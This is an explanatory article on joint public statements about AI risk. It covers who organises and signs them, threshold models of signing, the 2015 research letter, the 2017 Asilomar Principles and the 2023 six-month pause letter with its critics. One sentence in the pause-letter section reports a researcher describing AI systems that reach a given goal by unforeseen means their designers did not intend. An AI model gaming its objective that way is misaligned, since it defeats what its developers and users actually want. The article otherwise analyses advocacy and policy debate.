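# Who signs expert statements on AI risk, and how the coalitions behind them form

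## What a joint statement is and why people sign one

A joint statement on AI risk is a public text about the dangers of artificial intelligence, signed by a group of people. Since 2015, AI researchers, company heads and employees, winners of scientific prizes, and public figures from other fields have signed many of them. The shortest is one sentence, and the longest run to several pages. Signatories use some to ask for research or laws, others to ask for a halt to building more capable systems, and a few to say little more than that they are worried. The gravest danger they raise is extinction risk, the chance that AI causes human extinction.

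Scientists signed joint statements long before those on AI. In London on 9 July 1955, the philosopher Bertrand Russell presented a warning about nuclear war that Albert Einstein had signed shortly before his death. The warning led to the 1957 meeting of scientists in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, and the lasting organisation that followed, according to Pugwash's *London Launch of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955). The nuclear comparison appeals to the people behind AI statements. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, called for the kind of conversations that nuclear scientists had before the atomic bomb existed.

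### Four kinds of document

Newspapers tend to call all of these texts open letters, which hides large differences in what signers commit themselves to.

An open letter, in the strict sense, is a public text addressed to governments, companies or the public and published with a list of signatories. Its organiser (the person or body that drafts the text, collects the signatures and publishes it) has usually settled the wording before most signatories see it. They can only sign or decline, and they are responsible only for what the text says. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which explains a letter asking AI developers to stop training their largest systems for six months, opens with a disclaimer that its answers do not necessarily reflect the signatories' views.

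A negotiated conference statement is a text that participants at a meeting debate, revise and then endorse. The best-known example in this field is the Asilomar Principles of 2017, a list of aims for AI research and policy. The Future of Life Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* page lists them among the results of the institute's events. Because participants have had a chance to change the text, their endorsement is better evidence that they accept its details. But a determined minority can often get a sentence it dislikes removed.

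For a commissioned assessment report, governments or an international body appoint a chair and a panel to review the evidence. A group of governments did this for the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Contributors to such a report vouch for a summary of the research, including its disagreements, and make no joint demand.

A counter-letter is a joint statement issued in response to another one. In 2024, for example, experts published rival letters over SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Counter-letters help readers interpret a list of signatories. A name may be missing because the person disagreed or because they never read the email asking them to sign, and a counter-letter explains why some people chose not to.

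### The two most frequent organisers

Two American non-profits appear repeatedly. One, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), was founded in 2014. Its *Our people* page lists the physicist Anthony Aguirre as president and chief executive and Max Tegmark, also a physicist, as founder and chair. Most of FLI's money comes from a gift that the programmer Vitalik Buterin made in 2021. According to its *Finances* page, Elon Musk paid for its first research grants, it now refuses donations from AI companies and governments, and it spent $46.2 million in 2025, more than half of it on grants to other charities.

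Hendrycks is the executive director of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) in San Francisco. Its president came from Musk's AI company xAI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026). The grant-maker Open Philanthropy was an early backer. Its *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* (2022) records a grant of $5.16 million in November 2022, and its *Center for AI Safety Exit Grant (October 2023)* (2023) describes a last payment of $1.87 million, made eleven months later, as roughly a year of operating support.

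FLI and CAIS have ties to each other and to the industry. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, sits on FLI's board, has given it money and votes on its positions. He also sits on the board of CAIS, according to *Jaan Tallinn*, a profile from the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI). Hendrycks has advised xAI since 2023 for a salary of one dollar and no shares, according to SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025). These ties mean that advocates with settled views usually choose the words that hundreds of other people then sign. They don't discredit the signatories, who may know little about the organiser.

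### How organisers make a letter

A handful of people write a draft and may show it to a few prominent colleagues, whose objections could still change it. Organisers then send private invitations to sign. Those who accept are the invited signatories, as distinct from people who add their names later through a public form. Organisers have good reason to approach famous people first, since later invitees will ask who else has signed.

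Once enough people have signed, the organiser can send the text and the main names to journalists under embargo. The journalists get time to prepare their articles and promise not to publish before an agreed hour, so the text, names and press coverage appear together.

Many organisers let anyone sign a statement after its release. The web page for the six-month letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), has a button for signing next to a running count, which reached 31,810. Open forms also attract jokers and impostors, so someone has to check identities. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) confirmed signatories of its May 2023 extinction statement by email or through personal contact. The form for *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a November 2026 text against the AI company Anthropic led by CAIS, requires a name and email address, has optional fields for title and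 affiliation, and sends a confirmation email. A reply shows only that someone controls the address, so the organiser has to check the job title by other means.

### Why nobody wants to go first

This private preparation addresses people's reluctance to sign first. A researcher who signs a warning about human extinction alone may look like a crank, and an employee who criticises the industry may put their job at risk. Both dangers are much smaller for the five-hundredth person on a list. Each person's decision therefore depends on what the others do, so people wait for one another to sign.

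In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter assigned each person a threshold, the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person. Granovetter used the example of a crowd of 100 on the edge of a riot, but the same model applies to a group of ten possible signatories.

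Suppose their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The person with threshold 0 signs first, which leads the person with threshold 1 to sign. Those two names bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have signed. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, only the first person would sign, because everyone else would need to see at least two names.

The average threshold has moved from 4.5 to 4.6, so the two crowds of ten are the same by any ordinary description. Granovetter remarked that newspapers would still report one as a mob of radicals and the other as a lone troublemaker among solid citizens. He concluded that it is risky to infer individual dispositions from a collective outcome. Likewise, an open letter's failure is weak evidence that few people agreed with it.

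An organiser can help the second group by publishing all ten names at once. Let F(n) be the number of people whose threshold is n or lower. If n people have signed at one moment, F(n) will have signed at the next, so the list stops growing when F(n) = n. In the first group, F(0) = 1, F(1) = 2 and so on, and the list stops only at 10. In the second group, F(0) = 1 and F(1) = 1, so the list stops at 1. But F(10) = 10 in the second group too. If all ten names appeared at once, each person would see nine others, and since nobody's threshold is higher than 9, nobody would regret having signed. The second group therefore has two stopping points, and it cannot get from 1 to 10 by signing one at a time in public.

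An organiser can build the list of signatories by collecting names privately. People who agree in confidence risk little, because their names stay hidden until the others are ready, and they can even agree on condition that enough others do. The organiser then publishes all the names at once, so no one is ever the only public signatory. Signatories still have to trust the organiser not to leak the list or publish it before enough people have signed.

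The model takes people's thresholds as given, but some of the causes are easy to guess. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to need more colleagues on strike before joining than tenured teachers would. Employment seems to have mattered in AI as well. Meyer (2023) reported in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, held back from criticising any company while working for Google. Hinton signed the extinction statement within weeks of leaving.

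Publishing the names together also creates common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it too. Ten colleagues may each be worried, and suspect that the other nine are, but still say nothing because none of them can count on the rest knowing that the worry is shared. A published list of names removes that doubt once they have all seen it and seen each other discussing it. The Center for AI Safety says on its *Statement on AI Risk* page that one purpose of the statement is to create common knowledge.

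### Hidden opinions and sudden shifts

Thresholds explain why a list can grow quickly. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989), a paper on revolutions by the economist Timur Kuran, explains why the growth surprises everyone, including the participants. It starts from the fact that almost no one foresees revolutions. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, the CIA concluded in a study that his position was very secure. As late as the spring of 1978, Ruhollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately doubted that it would succeed.

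Kuran distinguished a person's private preference, which they would express in a secret ballot, from the public preference they declare. What people say in public depends on reputation and integrity. Reputation is the rewards and punishments that a declared position brings, which become more favorable as more people declare the same position. Integrity is the discomfort of saying something one does not believe, which grows with the distance between the private and declared views. In Kuran's notation, a person with private view x who declares y gets R(y) + N(y|x), where R stands for reputation and N for integrity.

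While the opposition looks small, staying silent is better for a person's reputation, so even people who dislike the government a good deal keep quiet, which keeps the opposition looking small. Then some minor event makes it look larger. Those with the strongest private objections now find it worthwhile to speak, which makes the opposition look larger still and leads people with milder objections to speak too. Nobody's private opinion has to change. Afterwards the upheaval looks inevitable because so many grievances have become visible.

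AI risk before 2023 fits this picture fairly well. The Center for AI Safety presented its statement as a way to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe dangers, and HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*, summarising a New York Times report, called it a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had spoken of their worries only in private. But Kuran assumed that each citizen is too unimportant to affect the outcome and so ignores it when choosing what to say, which poorly describes the head of a large AI company. The statement also came out two months after OpenAI released GPT-4, which impressed and alarmed many researchers. The list of names doesn't show which signatories had been hiding their opinion and which had only recently formed it.

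Kuran's reasoning also implies that once a position becomes respectable, people who do not much believe in it may publicly support it for the sake of their reputations. A long and fashionable list of signatories can therefore overstate how many people agree with a text, although a short list can understate it.

### Weaker texts, longer lists

An organiser can lower people's thresholds for signing by asking for less. Someone willing to be the tenth name under a general expression of concern may want a hundred others to sign before backing a ban, and some people will refuse to back a ban however many others sign. Hendrycks gave Meyer this sort of reason for keeping the extinction statement to 22 words. He said that a longer text can bury its main point and that "people might object to small details". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had declined to sign the six-month letter and complained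 that it lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed. He did sign the 22-word statement, which gave no technical detail and did not call for a pause. Meyer suspected that the lack of detail attracted company leaders because they could endorse the statement without limiting what they might do next.

Sat Singh, who writes the newsletter Sunshine FM, joked about the trade-off in August 2026: ten people can agree on a demand, the next hundred on a principle, and the next thousand that somebody should probably look into it. This is plausible for a fixed group of invitees, but it doesn't hold for published totals. The demanding six-month letter has 31,810 signatures, while the mild extinction statement appeared with a little over 350. Anyone could sign the letter through a form that stayed open long after release, whereas the statement's figure is from the day of publication, when experts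 and executives dominated the list. Musk, who had signed the six-month letter, was missing from the extinction statement at its release, so the milder text did not simply keep the earlier signatories and add more.

A more basic problem with signature totals is that they don't show how many people were asked to sign. If an organiser publishes 200 names, most people agreed if it wrote to 250, but if it wrote to 10,000, then 98 per cent declined, missed the message or never got round to answering. Organisers seldom publish the number of invitations. In its 2023 press release, the Center for AI Safety noted that no leaders from Meta had signed, but it didn't say how many people it had approached, at Meta or anywhere else. When a statement has a public form, nobody knows how many people saw the page and left without signing. The July 2026 statement by employees of frontier AI companies, the firms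 that build the most capable general models, is a partial exception, because readers can estimate a rough signing rate from the size of each company's staff.

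## The 2015 research letter and the 2017 Asilomar Principles

In the mid-2010s, some researchers who worried about advanced AI kept it to themselves. Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), a blogger's account, recounts a speaker's story about a postdoctoral researcher who hid his work on the subject from his professor, then learned that the professor was studying it in secret too. FLI held two meetings, in 2015 and 2017, that made such worries easier to voice, and each led to a public text with thousands of signatures.

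### The closed meeting in Puerto Rico

FLI held the first meeting in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015, with support from Jaan Tallinn and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. To encourage candour, the organisers kept journalists out and promised that nobody would share a participant's remarks without permission, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015).

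The scientific committee included Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, and all three founders of the AI company DeepMind. Because of their standing in the field, a sceptical researcher would have found their invitation harder to dismiss than one from a group of physicists and philosophers.

Most of the programme dealt with respectable subjects such as jobs, law and the obstacles to human-level AI. One session, on the Sunday evening, was about an "intelligence explosion". This is the idea that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, could make progress extremely fast. Elon Musk and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom were among the speakers. Most AI researchers at the meeting guessed that human-level AI would arrive before 2060, though some experts still thought it centuries away, according to Futurism's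 *What is AI?*

### A letter with little to object to

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) records that more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed an open letter by 11 January. They asked for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". An attached document suggested research topics in economics, law, computer security and formal methods (mathematical techniques for proving that a program behaves as intended).

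The letter, published by the Future of Life Institute (FLI) as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), doesn't mention extinction or superintelligence (AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks). It describes the dangers only as "potential pitfalls", alongside the hope that AI might help to end disease and poverty. The signatories wanted research on the benefits of AI to accompany work on making it more capable, so researchers in either area could sign without giving up or slowing their work. Some stood to gain, since Musk was about to fund FLI's first research grants.

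The signatories included people who now disagree sharply, among them Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who later shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Stephen Hawking, Musk, DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also signed. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun don't appear in FLI's caption to the Puerto Rico group photograph, so the organisers seem to have found important supporters outside the meeting. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time *AI Magazine*, the journal of the field's main professional society, printed *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), and the total on FLI's page is now 11,251.

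### Choosing principles at Asilomar

FLI held its second meeting from 5 to 8 January 2017 at the Asilomar conference grounds in Pacific Grove, California. The sponsors included Musk, Tallinn and Open Philanthropy. The attendance list Conn published for FLI in *Beneficial AI 2017* (2017) has a little over 150 names. LeCun and Bengio gave talks, and Sam Altman and Dario Amodei also attended. Amodei was then a research scientist at OpenAI, which Altman and Musk had co-founded (Future of Life Institute, *Participants & Attendees*, 2017). Altman, Amodei and Musk would later run competing AI companies.

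The organisers wanted to find out whether people in AI shared a vision of how to manage the technology. Before the conference, they read existing reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI, made a long list of the views in them, and merged the overlapping ones into draft principles. Then they surveyed the attendees, asked for improvements and additions, and revised the list heavily.

At the conference, small groups discussed the revised list. They proposed some new principles, reworded others, and in several cases wrote competing versions of the same principle. The organisers then surveyed all the attendees on every version of every principle. At least 90 per cent of participants supported each of the 23 principles on the final list, according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017).

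With 156 people voting, a principle would need 141 supporters, so sixteen people could block it. A threshold that high favours sentences that hardly anyone dislikes over sentences that most people feel strongly about. FLI's account doesn't give the vote on each principle or the versions that failed, so readers can't tell which principles only just passed or what the participants were unwilling to say.

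The Slate Star Codex blogger thought most of the principles were "generic platitudes" and found it very funny to watch brilliant people debate them over lunch. At his table, a Harvard philosophy professor calmly led everyone to what seemed in hindsight the right answers, while other tables reportedly came close to blows. Some participants rolled their eyes at the whole project.

He also noticed how the programme protected people's reputations. The organisers had placed an afternoon on superintelligence in the middle of days on less exotic subjects, so a nervous academic could claim to have come for the talks on unemployment. He joked that the conference did a great job of creating common knowledge that everyone valued research on giving AI the right goals, whether or not everyone did. That shared belief may have been mistaken. The postdoc and his professor had each underestimated how many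 colleagues shared their interest, but a conference full of applause could lead people to overestimate it.

### Wording for people with different forecasts

The last five principles ("Longer-term Issues") deal with advanced AI. The first, "Capability Caution", notes the lack of consensus and says "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Someone who expected human-level AI within twenty years could accept this, and so could someone who expected it to take centuries, as long as they didn't claim to be certain.

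In interviews with FLI, two signatories interpreted that sentence very differently. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, took it to mean that safety researchers should assume AI will become as capable as possible and prepare for that. Dan Weld of the University of Washington agreed with it as a matter of scientific caution. But it bothered him, because he thought it implied that superhuman AI was an immediate danger, and he was much more worried about job losses and terrorists using AI.

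The principle on risk leaves even more room for disagreement. It calls for efforts against catastrophic or existential risks to be "commensurate with their expected impact". Expected impact is usually the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. Suppose one signatory puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in ten and another at one in a million. Both can sign, although the first should want 100,000 times as much effort against the same catastrophe as the second.

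Another principle requires strict controls on systems designed for rapid recursive self-improvement. A person who thinks nobody will ever build such a system can agree to this without giving anything up.

*What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that LeCun, who is sceptical that AI threatens human existence, agreed to the principles. Bengio also agreed to them, and in 2023 he signed the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, while LeCun became one of the best-known critics of such warnings. Hinton, who had signed the 2015 letter with both of them, sided with Bengio. Neither Bengio nor LeCun had to abandon any of the principles, because the principles don't specify how likely a catastrophe is or what response would be adequate.

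### What the signatures committed people to

Researchers who signed the 2015 letter endorsed the view that safety research was important and timely. The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) cover many more topics, including privacy, autonomous weapons and the sharing of wealth, but they are voluntary. They set no deadlines and include no way to monitor or penalise signatories, and a researcher's signature doesn't bind their employer.

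An earlier meeting at Asilomar had more practical effect. In 1974 a committee of scientists called for a pause in some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and researchers observed it voluntarily. The next year about 140 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at Asilomar to agree on conditions for resuming the experiments. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) recounts how the US National Institutes of Health turned their recommendations on containment into guidelines for research funding in 1976. Laboratories that depended on public grants then had a strong reason to comply.

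The 2017 AI principles had no funder with that sort of power behind them, and private companies were already doing much of the leading research. Paul Berg, the biochemist who organised the meetings on DNA, had warned in 2008 that it would be too late to work out rules once company scientists dominated a field. He believed that scientists at publicly funded institutions should work them out with the wider public as early as possible.

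### Objections and the organisers' answers

Some people in AI objected immediately. Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher in Wisconsin, had attended the Puerto Rico meeting and signed the 2015 letter, but FLI didn't invite him to Asilomar. On 1 February 2017 he explained why he would not sign the principles. *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (Hibbard, 2017) points out that the principles call for explanations only when an AI system causes harm or helps to decide a court case. Hibbard wanted the public to know what every advanced system was for and how it worked. Without that, he argued, people would have to trust "technology elites" to interpret ambiguous principles fairly. One ambiguous principle he cited was that AI should conform to human values, when people's values and interests conflict.

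Hibbard had a stricter standard for signing than Weld, who signed despite his unease about what one principle implied. Hibbard believed that signing would also mean accepting what the principles left out. He thought that he or one of his co-authors could have argued for a strong transparency principle if FLI had invited them. That is plausible, since the small groups did add principles, but their proposal would have needed 90 per cent support from a group that included many people from technology companies.

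Others criticised the narrow choice of participants. Slate Star Codex described them as mostly Americans and Europeans, without comparable contacts among AI researchers in China and Russia, although arms races were one of the topics. Andrew Maynard, a specialist in the risks of new technology who had been at Asilomar, and Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy, criticised the exercise in *The Guardian*.

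Seven years later, Blue and Hogan complained that the public had no chance to shape the agenda and that prominent AI ethics researchers, who are concerned mainly with harms such as bias, surveillance, labour exploitation and concentrated power, were missing. They overstated the second point. FLI's attendance list includes Meredith Whittaker, whom they named as absent, and Kate Crawford, who studied the social effects of AI at Microsoft. But it does not include several of the other critics they mentioned, among them Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Joy Buolamwini. Blue and Hogan also put attendance at over 1,000, more than six times the number of names on the list.

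The organisers made modest claims for the text. In early 2017 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) said it hoped the principles would provide material for "vigorous discussion" and "aspirational goals". It opened all of them to comments online, under rules set out in *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles*. In November 2017 FLI invited both *Guardian* critics onto its podcast, and *Balancing the Risks of Future Technologies with Andrew Maynard and Jack Stilgoe* lists the public's say in the future among its subjects. These were reasonable responses to a charge of secrecy, but they didn't give outsiders a say in the wording, because the attendees had already voted on it.

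Patrick Lin, a participant and philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, thought the task was unusually hard. He told Gizmodo that the group was trying to set standards in a field with "no cohesive identity", according to Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse*. Biologists in 1975 had a fairly specific set of laboratory hazards to discuss, whereas the people at Asilomar in 2017 came from law, economics, philosophy and several branches of computer science, and their concerns ranged from parole decisions to superintelligence.

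### What became of the principles

More than 1,500 people had signed the principles by the end of January 2017, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017), and the total is now 5,720. Blue and Hogan consider the principles harmful but credit them with influencing many later lists of AI principles. In June 2023 a member of the California Assembly introduced a resolution, the California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), to support them as guiding values for AI development and policy. *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), an entry in the AGORA policy database, lists the resolution as enacted. The resolution expresses an opinion and doesn't require companies to do anything.

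Other experts have since used the name. After a conference at the same site in April 2026, its secretariat issued a separate set of principles on AI in nuclear and biological security. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) states that over 100 experts took part in the discussions, but that the secretariat itself adopted the text. The 2026 text is therefore weaker evidence of what the participants believed than a list that needed 90 per cent of their votes.

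The 2017 principle on racing was probably the hardest to honour: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." It doesn't define those standards, so a company can claim to comply while its critics say it is cutting corners. There is some evidence of cooperation, such as the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 to work together on AI safety. But companies can share research and still shorten their own tests when a rival is about to release a new model.

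FLI itself was dissatisfied by March 2023. In its letter calling for a six-month pause, it quoted the Asilomar principle that advanced AI needs careful planning and management, said that this wasn't happening, and warned of a dangerous race. The letter didn't identify any safety checks that a company had skipped. Blue and Hogan cited Google's firing of the AI ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell as evidence that good principles don't change how companies behave. The firings are better evidence of how Google treated internal critics than of whether developers cut corners on safety. To judge whether developers cut corners, outsiders would need to know which tests each company had planned and which it dropped under pressure from competitors, and the principles don't require anyone to publish this.

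## The March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause

In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, FLI published a far more demanding text than either of its earlier ones. The signatories called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and to include all the main developers. If the companies couldn't arrange that quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

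The Future of Life Institute's letter asked laboratories and outside experts to spend the six months writing shared safety rules, with independent experts auditing and overseeing them. The rules were meant to ensure that systems following them were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called for governments to create dedicated regulators, track large stocks of computing power, make developers liable for harm and fund safety research. Companies could keep selling existing models, and most AI research could continue. The letter quoted OpenAI's statement that developers might at some point need independent review before training new systems, and said that point had come.

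Margaret Mitchell, one of the AI ethics researchers Google had fired, complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful". FLI answered that the amount of computation used in training is a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply above some threshold. But nobody outside OpenAI could have said exactly where that threshold lay, because the letter contains no figure and OpenAI had kept the details of GPT-4 to itself, as Akhil (2023) pointed out in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*.

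### Invitations and impostors

Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits working on AI. Everyone else first saw it when FLI asked them to sign, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023). Struckman and Kupiec report in *Why They're Worried* (2023) that FLI personally approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures in the weeks before publication. Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari signed alongside Bengio and Russell. Some employees of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also signed, but nobody from OpenAI did.

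FLI had sent the letter out under embargo, but someone shared it on social media, and pranksters added names before FLI was ready to publish. The first list included Sam Altman, the Chinese president Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, according to Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess*. LeCun denied on Twitter that he had signed. In *FLI open letter*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one reader offered to help check prominent names by email, guessing that this would delay those names by 6 to 48 hours and preserve trust in the list.

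FLI removed the fake signatures and stopped displaying new ones while its staff checked them. By 31 March it could say that every name at the top of the list was genuine, but it gave no such assurance about the thousands further down.

These checks probably explain why the published totals disagree so much. *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023) reported the first day's figure. On 31 March, Reuters gave a total of over 1,800, while FLI's newsletter claimed over 30,000. Most of that difference must be names that FLI had received but not yet displayed. Struckman and Kupiec put the total above 50,000 by late May, well over the 31,810 now on FLI's page. The lower number is safer to quote because FLI may have removed joke signatures, duplicates and people it couldn't reach.

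### Why people signed

Struckman and Kupiec, two computer science students at MIT, wanted to know what the less famous signatories thought. They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories with public addresses and to nearly every early signatory connected to MIT. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories. The others could answer one of two written questionnaires. The respondents came from five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and company heads.

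Hardly any of the signatories who responded had signed in the hope of a pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anyone who signed expected one. Many still sympathised with the idea, and one anonymous respondent struggled to think of a moment in history when a six-month "cool-down" wouldn't have helped. In the questionnaires, people rated separately, from 1 to 5, whether a moratorium was necessary and whether it would happen.

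A large majority also did not share the letter's most extreme fears. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought FLI had made the wrong request for the wrong reasons, and another signatory had not read the whole text. Benjamin Rosman, a South African computer scientist, said people sign a document like this if, on average, it matches what they believe. All of them still agreed that companies were developing AI too fast.

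This is a course paper without peer review, and the students who wrote it warn of an "exceptionally small sample size". About three-quarters of their emails produced nothing. People with reservations may have been keener to explain themselves than people who fully agreed with the letter, which would make the signatories look more doubtful than they were. Apart from one former Microsoft executive, the students heard only from people who had signed, so they could not compare signatories with people who refused. They mostly write "several" or "many" instead of giving counts. The paper is good evidence that people signed for very different reasons, but weak evidence of how common each reason was. In a *Wired* passage quoted by MIT News, Will Knight went further and wrote that relatively few of the people behind the letter saw a looming threat to humanity.

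### Three audiences and a long list of worries

Some signatories didn't expect a pause but hoped to influence the developers. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. He believed they had slowed down a little, though he admitted that nobody could know. FLI similarly thought that companies would like to pause but feared losing ground to competitors, and that a joint commitment would remove that fear. Perilli didn't believe that people with a once-in-a-lifetime chance to build human-level AI would let a group of researchers get in their way.

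Others wanted to reach regulators. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, said a thousand signatures wouldn't make a difference but regulators would. Phillip Isola of MIT, who had spent a year at OpenAI, was encouraged by how quickly the American government was moving, although he expected the government to "mess it up".

The letter's third audience was the public. Joe Kwon, who works on making models more reliable in unfamiliar situations, would have been happy with the attention even if the moratorium failed. Baeza-Yates signed despite his objections, partly because the main signatories were famous enough for the letter to have an impact. Later signatures added for that reason are not independent endorsements of the text.

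The signatories' worries all stemmed from systems that even their makers couldn't explain. Winfield called this "bad engineering" and imagined applying the motto "move fast and break things" to railways. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it for good results), described how a system can find an unforeseen way to achieve the goal it was given, which may not be the goal its designers intended.

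Beyond that, their concerns varied. Most interviewees brought up job losses, but very few mentioned the environment. Vardi expected phishing emails to become more common and more convincing, and Rosman feared that criminals would clone people's voices to fake kidnappings. Isola worried most about military use. Camilo Rojas, a researcher at MIT, disliked products that present ChatGPT as a "coach", because people form strong bonds with coaches. Winfield was angry about the treatment of content moderators in Kenya, and Reiner about companies becoming more powerful than many countries.

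None of them thought AI could be left entirely to the free market, but they differed on remedies. Perilli wanted the power to inspect training data and methods, but he didn't want OpenAI to stop what it was doing. Rosman wanted to keep the largest models from the general public. Barto wanted strong rules for industry that didn't restrict research. Vardi and Isola raised the possibility of treating advanced AI like nuclear and biological weapons. James Koppel, one of the few whose main fear was extinction, opposed building anything more powerful than GPT-4 and argued that even a 1 per cent chance of wiping out humanity was too high. Some wanted to change how universities train computer scientists, for example by requiring philosophy classes.

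A six-month pause would satisfy almost none of the letter's signatories. But the proposal was specific enough to attract attention, and each signatory could interpret it as a response to their own concern.

### The reply from AI ethics researchers

The first source in the letter's footnotes is a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", a nickname for language models that string words together by probability without understanding them. FLI cited it as evidence that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks. Emily Bender, a linguist and one of the paper's authors, objected that its warnings were about the power of the people who control AI, about oppression, and about damage to the environment and to the supply of reliable information, not about AI becoming too powerful.

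Max Tegmark of FLI told Reuters that citing someone implies only that they endorse the sentence that cites them. Bender did not endorse the sentence, so the citation was a mistake even by that standard. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher FLI had cited, also complained, saying that AI doesn't need to reach human-level intelligence to worsen dangers such as nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks, whom FLI also cited, stood by the letter.

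Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) issued a counter-letter on 31 March, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of FLI's proposals, including watermarks to distinguish synthetic media from real. But they thought talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerated what the systems could do and made it harder to hold anyone responsible. People who believe a machine has a mind may trust its output too readily and blame it for harm, when the company that built it is responsible.

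Gebru and colleagues blamed FLI's priorities on longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is among the most important moral tasks. They said companies were already exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale, synthetic media was spreading, and a few people were gaining too much power. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to answer for what their products generate. They also wanted people already affected by AI, such as artists, gig workers and traumatised content moderators, to have a say. The group rejected FLI's aim of giving society time to adapt, arguing that the AI race results from companies' decisions, which regulation can change.

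Timnit Gebru and her co-authors overstated their case when they wrote that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. It mentioned propaganda and job losses, and proposed liability for developers. But it did not mention data workers or artists, and the pause would not have helped them. Gebru found it ironic that the signatories wanted to stop the training of systems beyond GPT-4 while ignoring the many problems with GPT-4 itself, which OpenAI could have kept selling throughout the pause. The Future of Life Institute later replied that present harms are also "deeply concerning", but this doesn't answer her objection.

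The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan reached much the same conclusion by a different argument. He accepted that losing control of AI was a valid long-term concern, but thought exaggerating it would encourage companies to lock down their models, which would make it harder for outsiders to work on existing security flaws.

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) argues that the debate over AI is more complicated than the fight between two hostile camps that newspaper readers could easily have seen in it. The paper identifies a real disagreement about how likely AI is to escape human control, but notes that people on both sides support many of the same policies. The interviews with signatories support this view. Winfield and Reiner signed the letter even though they shared the critics' anger about labour and corporate power.

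### A milder letter from the AI establishment

Nineteen past, current and incoming presidents of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) also published a letter. They offered a "balanced perspective", saying that AI was already helping doctors screen for cancer and biologists determine protein structures. They acknowledged errors, bias, threats to privacy, misuse and effects on jobs, and said that researchers were working hard on these problems.

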